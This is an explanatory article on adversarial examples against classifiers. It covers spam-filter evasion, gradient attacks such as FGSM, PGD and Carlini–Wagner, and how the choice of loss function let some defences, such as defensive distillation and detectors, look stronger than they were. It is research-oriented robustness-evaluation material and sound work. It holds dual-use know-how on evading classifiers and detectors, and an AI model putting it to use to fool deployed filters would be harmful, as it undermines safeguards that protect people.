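# How an attacker's goal is specified in adversarial example attacks, from image classifiers to generative models

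## What adversarial examples are and how they were found

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses in order to make a trained machine-learning model fail in a specified way. In the best-known cases, someone changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and an image-recognition program that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it an ostrich. The change to the input is called the perturbation. Spam padded with innocent words to get past a filter is also an adversarial example, and researchers were studying that kind almost a decade before the photographs.

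What counts as failure depends on the attacker. A spammer wants a message to be delivered and still sell something, while a researcher testing an image classifier may be satisfied with any wrong label. To search for adversarial examples, or measure how well a model resists them, people first have to write the attacker's goal in a form that a computer can optimise and check. They have to specify which failure counts, what quantity the search should increase or decrease, which inputs the attacker may use, and how to tell whether the attack worked. These choices are fairly easy for a model that picks one of ten labels, and much harder for a model that writes paragraphs.

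### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. To the classifier the input is a row of numbers: a grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is 784 of them. A neural network multiplies these by learned numbers, its weights, passes the results through simple nonlinear functions, repeats this over several layers, and ends with one raw score for each label. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

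$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier has three labels with logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

A training loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. In the example, it is about 0.17 if the first label is correct and about 2.17 if the second is. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times.

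An attacker can use the same calculus but hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For the digit, this gives 784 numbers, one for each pixel, that measure how fast the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A small step along this gradient makes the classifier's answer worse. Computing the gradient requires the weights or a good enough copy of the model.

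An untargeted attack succeeds when the model's output is wrong, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives an output the attacker chose beforehand. If a digit classifier with ten labels is shown a 3, an untargeted attacker succeeds with any of the other nine labels, but a targeted attacker who wants a 7 succeeds only with that label. With only two labels the two goals are the same, so early researchers working on spam didn't need the distinction.

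### From spam filters to image networks

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and gains. Their filter was naive Bayes, the standard choice at the time. It scores each word by how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer tries to maximise the gain from getting a message through minus the cost of changing it. The spammer therefore looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, and leaves the message alone if those changes would cost more than delivery is worth.

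In the experiments, getting a message delivered was worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word cost one, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408. Dalvi and colleagues also built a second filter that anticipated the spammer's best strategy. It missed 93 under the word-adding attack, about as many as the ordinary filter missed with no attack. This result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer does not suspect the filter has adapted.

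In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their spammer has an ideal message, the one that makes the best sales pitch, and can send test messages to see which ones get through. The aim is to find a message that passes with the lowest weighted count of differences from the ideal. For filters that add up word scores, with every change weighted equally, they proved that a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem is enough to find a message with at most twice the minimum count. Against two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median number of word changes was between 10 and 34, depending on the filter and the word list. In over half the runs, the count was within 17% of the minimum. These medians leave out the runs in which the search never got started, 16.3% of them for one filter and 27.6% for the other.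 The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000.

Both papers describe an attacker who stops as soon as the message passes. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues thought this was the wrong goal, because a defender can shift the threshold slightly and stop a sample that barely passes. Their attacker instead seeks the lowest "malicious" score within a fixed distance of the original by following the gradient of that score with respect to the input. Using the gradient let the method attack nonlinear models, including neural networks.

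Their demonstration on handwritten digits looks much like later attacks. It altered an image of a 3 until a simple classifier labeled it a 7, though the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. A more realistic test used malware hidden in PDF files. The classifier counted keywords in the file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them tends to corrupt the file. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. An attacker who could not see the classifier and trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

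Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in these tests. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the attack's gradient-based search. Far from the decision boundary, the network's score was nearly flat, so its gradient was close to zero and the search stalled after a few steps. When they added a term to the attacker's objective that moved the file towards known legitimate files, many of the stalled attacks succeeded. The network had looked secure because the original objective provided too little gradient to guide the search, a problem that recurs throughout the later literature. The 2020 paper *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* credits this work with anticipating the discovery of adversarial examples for deep networks.

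That discovery came at the end of 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the term "adversarial examples". They wanted to know whether a network that recognises objects well also gives the same answer when an image changes slightly, as most people assumed. Their attacker picks a wrong label and looks for the smallest change to the image that makes the network output it. They found such a change for every network and image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the period, labelled every altered image in one set an ostrich, whatever it showed. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps of the 255 in an ordinary image file. Random noise did far less harm. One digit classifier still got about half its images right under noise so heavy that people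 could hardly read them.

More surprisingly, an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in half and trained networks on each half. Examples that always fooled a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5% to 8% on networks trained on the other, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same perturbations by about 40% or more, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. Networks with no training images in common were therefore vulnerable to some of the same perturbations.

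It is less clear how far this carries over to larger models. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) examined minimal perturbations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that they transferred relatively little between deep networks compared with the earlier MNIST results. The attacker's goal may partly explain this. An attacker who seeks the smallest possible change ends up just past one model's boundary, and another model's boundary may be in a slightly different place.

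### Why such examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy pockets of very low probability, so densely distributed that almost every image is near one, much as every real number is near a rational one. Others blamed overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that linear behaviour is enough to cause them when a model has many inputs.

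Take a linear score, the sum of each input times its weight, $w^\top x$. Add a perturbation $\eta$ and the score changes by $w^\top \eta$. If no single input may move by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker does best to move each one by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the score then moves by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average absolute weight. The limit on each pixel stays where it was as $n$ grows, while the effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$. Suppose there are 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.25. The score moves by 19.6. Moving every pixel by the same amount in a random direction would typically shift it by about 0.7 if the weights are all of similar size, because most of the changes cancel. The arithmetic thus explains why noise is so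 harmless and a chosen perturbation so damaging.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model (logistic regression) that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, a change that is visible but leaves the digits legible. For deep networks, they assumed that the loss is close to linear near each image and took one step along the sign of the input gradient, which they named the fast gradient sign method. The step fooled one deeper digit network on 89.4% of images. The success of such a simple method is their main evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

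The linear argument explains how a small change can have a large effect, but it explains less about why the weights point in directions that mean nothing to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that those directions carry real information about the label. For a two-class problem with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation of each input, $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)] \geq \gamma$ with $\gamma$ positive. Many features could be useful without being robust. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn a faint texture that predicts "cat" as readily as it learns ears, and an attacker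 can reverse the texture while leaving the ears in place.

In their central experiment, they took the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and perturbed each one until a standard network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat" and a ship marked "frog". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose the new classes at random, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

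Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a small visible trace of the new class leaked into the images. To deal with this, they ran a second version of the experiment in which they moved all images of a given class to the same wrong class, so that everything a person can see in the images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%, which it can only have done by learning from the perturbations.

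If the fragile features belong to the data, networks trained separately should find many of the same ones, which would explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the relabelled images made with one network. The designs that learned more from those images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples. This is the pattern their account predicts, though five designs is a small sample.

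*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a third account, based on the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a class. It defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, such as cat, as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Natural photographs of one class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions, by two different measures, but the paper estimates that a standard network's cat region extends along about 3,060. Nearly every image in that region looks like static to a person. A region that fills so much of the space passes close to every point, including every photograph of a dog. On this view, an adversarial example is the image reached by moving a short distance from a dog photograph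 into the cat region.

The same was true of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Its region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks that differ in how well they withstand untargeted attacks. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions that were farther from random starting points. Even the best had around 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure.

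This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because of how Salvatore and colleagues sample a region. They start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the sample is still almost pure noise, and a cloud of pure noise has close to the full 3,072 dimensions. A short distance to the region therefore tends by itself to produce a high measured dimension. The direct test would be to train a network to shrink its regions and see whether it becomes robust, but none of the 18 networks was trained this way.

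### Evidence that separates the explanations

Szegedy and colleagues had already found adversarial examples for linear classifiers, so deep nonlinearity cannot be a requirement, which rules out some of the early guesses. The simple linear explanation also has a problem. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks which take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, do better than a single step along the sign of the gradient. If a network were linear around each image, that single step would be the best possible attack under a limit on each pixel, as it is for logistic regression. Curvature therefore matters, although it is still true that many small changes add up.

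The relabelling experiment is evidence against any view on which the perturbations are meaningless quirks of one network, because training on such quirks would not help another network recognise real photographs. The result is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, since a weighted sum of hundreds of faintly predictive pixels is a useful feature that a small perturbation can reverse. The feature account gives a reason why training would arrive at such weights, and the linear account explains how the perturbation reverses the feature.

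Another experiment in the same paper has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues tried to filter the fragile features out of a training set, and reported that ordinary training on the filtered set produced a fairly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and tested the network against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. They attribute the gap to fragile features that survived the filtering.

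Fragile features do not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, citing examples that Preetum Nakkiran built to fool one network without exploiting such features. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs" and offer a way to distinguish them from other adversarial examples. They made one set of adversarial images with an ordinary targeted attack, and a second, "non-transferring" set with an attack that had to fool the chosen network but not similarly trained ones. They then applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts to both sets. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label, compared with only 3.9% of the non-transferring images. The correct label returned for 85.7% of the non-transferring images. A network trained on relabelled non-transferring images also learned nothing useful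 about ordinary photographs.

This is the clearest evidence so far that adversarial examples come from at least two different weaknesses, though Crawford and colleagues think that real examples fall along a continuum between them. Their method assumes that networks trained from different random starts learn similar boundaries, which will not hold for every design or dataset.

They also found that the mix of bugs and fragile features depends on the size of the perturbation. Among successful attacks on a standard network, bugs were a sizeable share when the permitted change was very small, and fragile features predominated as the limit rose. If that holds generally, it would help to explain why attacks transfer between networks only some of the time. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would find more bugs specific to one network, while an attacker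 who wants the most confident error within a fixed limit, as Biggio and colleagues did, would rely more on features that other networks share.

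## Turning the attacker's goal into a loss function

An attacker who looks for the smallest change that works is solving a different problem from one who looks for the worst error within a fixed limit. Most attacks on classifiers take one of these two forms. Let $x$ be the original image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation, and $C$ the function that returns the classifier's label. An attacker who wants the label $t$ with the least change faces a minimum-distance problem:

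$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

An attacker who will take any wrong label, but may change the image only up to a limit $\epsilon$, faces a bounded-loss problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $L$ is a surrogate loss, a function the attacker can optimise in place of the real goal, which is a wrong label. The size $\|\delta\|$ is usually the number of changed pixels ($L_0$), the Euclidean length of the change ($L_2$) or the largest change to any one pixel ($L_\infty$). These sizes don't necessarily match what a person would notice.

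The minimum-distance problem gives a distance for each image, so a researcher can see how many attacks would succeed at any limit. The bounded-loss problem shows only whether the attack succeeds on each image at one limit. Researchers usually report the robust accuracy, which is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Robust accuracy at one limit may not hold at another. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies how comparisons between models change as the limit grows.

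An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. An adversarial example proves that the classifier can fail, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it is robust, because the attacker may have optimised the wrong objective. Several defences have looked strong for that reason.

### From a label to a penalty

The label condition is what makes the minimum-distance problem hard. Under most small changes to an image the label stays the same, and then it switches abruptly, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore dropped the condition and put a penalty in its place:

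$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\| + \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The loss is typically the cross-entropy for the target label, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily distance is penalized. If $c$ is large, the best choice is to leave the image unchanged, while if $c$ is close to zero, the attacker gets the target label but changes the image a lot. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem repeatedly with different values of $c$ to look for the closest image that the network labels $t$. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but the losses of neural networks are not, so the distance an attacker finds may be larger than the true minimum.

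### Climbing to a high loss within a limit

For the bounded-loss problem, Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as a straight line near the image: $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^\top\nabla_x L$. As with the linear score in the previous section, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient. The fast gradient sign method is therefore

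$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation, and with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 it caused a CIFAR-10 network to have an error rate of 87%. But the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at the end of the step.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the standard remedy for problems with limits, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random point within the limit and computes the gradient there. Each pixel then moves by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient. If a pixel has gone further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the attacker sets it back to the edge of the permitted range. This correction is the projection, written $\Pi$. The attacker then computes a new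 gradient and repeats:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

Take a pixel with an original value of 0.50, an $\epsilon$ of 0.03 and an $\alpha$ of 0.01. The pixel must stay between 0.47 and 0.53. If it starts at 0.51 and the gradient stays positive, it reaches 0.53 after two steps, and the projection holds it there. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed in the meantime, the next step takes the pixel back to 0.52. The one-step method has no way to make that correction. (The name says "descent" although the attacker is climbing, because maximising a loss is the same as minimising its negative.)

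PGD could still get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is low. To find out how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as randomly chosen points. They conjectured that no attacker who relies only on gradients will find a much higher loss than PGD. They then used PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, and reported robust accuracies of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

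The restart experiment is good evidence that PGD finds a loss near the highest such an attacker can reach. But that loss was cross-entropy, and a high cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong label.

### Seven losses compared

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven surrogate losses on the minimum-distance problem. They put the constant on the loss instead of the distance and minimised

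$$\|\delta\| + c\,f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ is designed to reach zero or below when the classifier returns the target label. They ran each loss on 1,000 MNIST instances, with 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of $c$. The table gives their results for randomly chosen target labels. A "gap" is the highest value among the other labels minus the target's value.

| Surrogate loss | Success rate | Mean $L_2$ change, successes only |
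|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Another logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Gap between probabilities, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Gap between logits, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

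The 3.22 in the third row leaves out the 56% of attempts that failed, which were probably the harder ones, so it is not the best result. When the attacker had to reach the most difficult target label, the three losses in the middle of the table succeeded only 17% to 24% of the time, while the other four still never failed. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but a loss that fails half the time is surely worse. Cross-entropy is the worst of the four reliable losses, needing 25% more distortion than the loss based on the gap between logits. Their printed formulas for the two logarithmic losses seem to contain sign errors, which makes it hard to tell why one did better than the other.

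They attribute the differences to the constant $c$. Along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. To get the search moving, the attacker needs a very large $c$, averaging about a million for the loss based on the 0.5 threshold. A few steps later that $c$ is far too large, so the search moves towards the target label without keeping the distance small. The gradient of the gap between logits changes much less, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

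The loss they adopted for their attacks is

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

When $\kappa$ is zero, the loss stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the others, so the attack produces an image right at the decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$ requires the target's logit to lead by $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner could therefore use the same formula to find either the closest adversarial example or a more confident one, and they used confident examples to transfer attacks from an ordinary network to a defended one.

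### How a defence hid the gradient

The defence they had in mind was defensive distillation, which had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Its designers trained a network with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a constant $T$, called the temperature. They used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design, again dividing the logits by $T$. They removed the division when the second network went into use.

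Carlini and Wagner found that the second network compensates for the division by learning logits about $T$ times larger. At a temperature of 100, the summed absolute value of the logits averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Without the division, softmax turns such logits into a probability of almost exactly 1 for one label and 0 for the rest. In 32-bit arithmetic the small probabilities usually round to zero, and so does the gradient that the earlier attacks relied on.

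The logit-based attack succeeded on every image under all three distance measures. On MNIST, the average number of pixels it had to change rose from 16 to 19. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60. That perturbation is still small, but the increase is larger than Carlini and Wagner's summary, "almost no value", suggests. The older attack of Szegedy and colleagues also worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it the new loss or divided the logits by $T$ before computing cross-entropy. Dividing the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they said they could not explain why.

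### What happens when the logits grow

A classifier with three labels is enough to show the effect. Suppose an image produces logits of 4, 3 and 1, with the correct label first. The probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.705$, or about 0.35. The correct label leads the next one by a margin of 1. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy follows its gradient with respect to the logits,

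$$(p_1-1,\ p_2,\ p_3) = (-0.295,\ 0.259,\ 0.035),$$

which means lowering the first logit and raising the others, mainly the second. An attacker who maximises the margin loss, $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, follows $(-1,\ 1,\ 0)$.

Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the label the classifier gives any image, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool. But the logits are now 400, 300 and 100, and the second label's probability is about $4\times10^{-44}$. A computer using 32-bit numbers stores the first probability as exactly 1, which makes the first entry of the cross-entropy gradient exactly 0. The other entries are so small that the hardware may round them to 0 as well. Under a limit on each pixel, PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still work with a tiny gradient, but a gradient of zero leaves the attacker's image unchanged. The margin loss goes from −1 to −100, but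 its gradient with respect to the logits is still $(-1,\ 1,\ 0)$.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They attacked it with PGD on cross-entropy, first using the original logits and then dividing them by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a lower and much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

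They also pointed out that the margin loss is not completely safe, because its value still depends on the scale of the logits and an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, DLR is $(3-4)/(4-1)=-1/3$. After the multiplication it is $-100/300$, which is still $-1/3$, so its gradient with respect to the image is also unchanged. The denominator favours images on which the top two labels are close together and the third is well behind, which is where the label is about to change. The formula needs at least three labels.

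| Loss the attacker maximises | Logits 4, 3, 1 | Logits 400, 300, 100 | Gradient after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$ | 0.35 | about $4\times10^{-44}$ | vanishes |
| Probability margin, $\max_{i\neq y}p_i-p_y$ | −0.45 | −1 | vanishes |
| Logit margin, $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$ | −1 | −100 | remains |
| DLR | −1/3 | −1/3 | remains |

Croce and Hein tested how much the choice of loss matters for ordinary defences by running the same attacks with different losses on 43 models trained to resist changes limited in $L_\infty$. With the best standard version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.8% using cross-entropy, 50.4% using the logit margin and 50.5% using DLR. Their own version of PGD, which halves the step size when progress stalls, lowered these figures to 54.0%, 49.5% and 48.5%. On average, changing the loss made more difference than improving the search. For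 individual models, the logit margin was sometimes as much as 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better, which is the main argument for DLR. For models trained against $L_2$ changes, the choice of loss hardly mattered.

Since no one loss was best everywhere, Croce and Hein combined several attacks into AutoAttack. It runs their improved PGD with cross-entropy and with a targeted form of DLR, along with an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and one that uses no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. Other researchers have tried to reduce the effect of rounding errors on the attacker's gradient. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025)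 describes one loss designed for this purpose, MIFPE, by Yu and colleagues.

Rescaling does not always solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the reported robustness of all thirteen published defences they examined. One defence trained a network to place images of each label near a fixed point for that label, and classified a new image by the nearest point. Its designers had tested it by treating the negative distances as logits and maximising cross-entropy. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with the distance to a wrong label's fixed point, which they minimised for each wrong label in turn. This loss follows the rule the classifier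 uses to choose a label, and it reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

The attacker's step rule can make the choice of loss look more important than it is. Tramèr and colleagues usually see a difference of a few percentage points or less between cross-entropy and the logit margin. In one defence's original evaluation, however, the attack's success rate was 8.5% with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin. They traced the gap to code that left out the sign function in the PGD step, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient ranged from 1 when the network was unsure to 0.00001 or less when it was confident, while the margin's gradient varied by at most about a factor of ten.

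### When a higher loss is not a stronger attack

Tramèr and colleagues want a loss to be easy to optimise and consistent, meaning that a higher value always gives a stronger attack. A vanishing gradient makes a loss hard to optimise. Inconsistency is a more serious fault, because even a perfect optimiser could maximise the loss and still produce an image that the classifier labels correctly.

Their clearest case is a defence by Yin and colleagues, which Tramèr and colleagues initially expected to withstand attack. It combines an ordinary classifier with a set of detectors, one for each label. The classifier picks a label, the detector for that label scores the image, and the system rejects the image if the score is too low. An attacker therefore needs a wrong label and a high score from that label's detector. Yin and colleagues tested the defence with a loss that first made the classifier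 choose a wrong label and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong labels. Suppose the classifier now labels a dog "frog". The loss can keep rising because the "ship" detector gives a higher score, but this does not help the attacker because the system checks only the "frog" detector.

Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong label in turn. They used the logit margin to make the classifier return that label, then raised only the score of that label's detector. This reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images. A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and returns the label whose detector gives the highest score. The designers had again maximised the highest score among the wrong labels, but that score can rise without changing the label if all the scores rise together. A loss that compared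 the target's score with the highest of the others reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

The new attack made a separate run for each of the nine wrong labels, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. That is probably not the main reason, because accuracy fell by only another 1% when Tramèr and colleagues then doubled the number of steps and added random restarts.

When an untargeted goal is hard to express as a loss, attackers commonly run a targeted attack on each wrong label and keep whichever attempt works. A good loss is often easier to write for "make this a frog" than for "make this anything but a dog". Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a substitute for this procedure that takes less computation but is often less accurate. Attacking every label takes more computation as the number of labels grows, so they sampled 100 targets on ImageNet, which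 has 1,000 labels.

A loss can also leave out part of the goal. Another of the thirteen defences detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and rejecting it if the logits shift too much in favour of another label. Ordinary PGD pushes the network to an abnormally high confidence in the wrong label, and this is one of the signs that the detector picks up. A higher cross-entropy could therefore make the attack easier to catch. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image $x_t$ with a different label and minimised the squared distance between the two sets of logits,

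$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the attacked image would look unremarkable to the detector. This always fooled the classifier. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught only 17% of these attacks, or 10% in a more expensive version with ten sources of noise. When the attackers also averaged the loss over random noise, it caught none.

An attack with an inconsistent loss can still break a weak defence. One of the thirteen defences combines three networks and returns the majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three sets of probabilities and maximised cross-entropy on the average. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because two confident networks can outvote the third whatever the average is. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. An inconsistent loss is a problem when an attack fails, because the failure may be due to the loss rather than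 the strength of the model.

### Cross-entropy and the middle range

Cross-entropy is inconsistent whenever there are more than two labels, because it depends only on the probability of the correct label, while the classifier's answer depends on whether some other label has a higher probability. If the correct label's probability is above one half, no other label can have a higher one, and the attack has failed. If it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels, some other label must have a higher one, and the attack has succeeded. With ten labels, a cross-entropy below 0.69 therefore always means failure, one above 2.30 always means success, and one between those values can mean either.

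A constructed example in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that maximizing cross-entropy can fail to produce a misclassified input even when the search is perfect. The attacker may move a two-dimensional input by a distance of up to 0.8. Within that range, the classifier still labels the point with the highest cross-entropy correctly, but it mislabels the point with the highest margin. The example does not show that this problem is common.

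Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, looked for it in real networks and named the results "high-loss non-adversarial examples". They give two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, each changed by at most 8/255 per pixel. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 30.3% and the most likely wrong label 20.2%, so the attack fails, with a cross-entropy of 1.196. In the second, the correct label has 34.7% and one wrong label 57.5%, so the attack succeeds, even though the cross-entropy is lower, at 1.057. In the failed version, the probability taken from the correct label was spread over several wrong ones, so none of them overtook it.

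To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks with PGD on cross-entropy and with several other methods. On ResNet-18, PGD failed on 190 images where the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded. PGD's failed versions of these images had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher, on average, than the successful Carlini–Wagner versions. Across their comparisons, they put the rate at 1.5% to 3% of images. This is a small effect compared with the broken defences, but it can change the ranking of models whose reported robustness differs by a percentage point or two.

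Their remedy is to maximise the difference between the highest probability of any wrong label and the probability of the correct one. This objective matches the attacker's goal because the difference is positive exactly when the classifier's label is wrong. Maximising it directly tends to get stuck, so their method, sequential difference maximization (SDM), works in stages. In the first stage, the attacker only lowers the correct label's probability. In each later stage, the attacker also lowers the probability of one of the competing labels, starting with the second most probable and moving down the ranking, so that the freed probability goes to the leading wrong label. Each stage starts from the image the last one produced, and the cycle may repeat. An earlier version appeared in *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025).

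On the 190 images that PGD had missed, SDM failed on only 20. Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-34 network under four kinds of adversarial training. The average success rate was 49.3% for PGD, 52.5% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 54.3% for SDM. The Carlini–Wagner attack, published in 2016, therefore already provided well over half of SDM's advantage over PGD. On average, SDM came within 0.25 percentage points of AutoAttack while using 15% to 20% of the computation. That saving may be its most useful result. On one large ImageNet model, AutoAttack took 112 hours to reach a success rate of 70.5%, while SDM reached 70.3% in about three hours.

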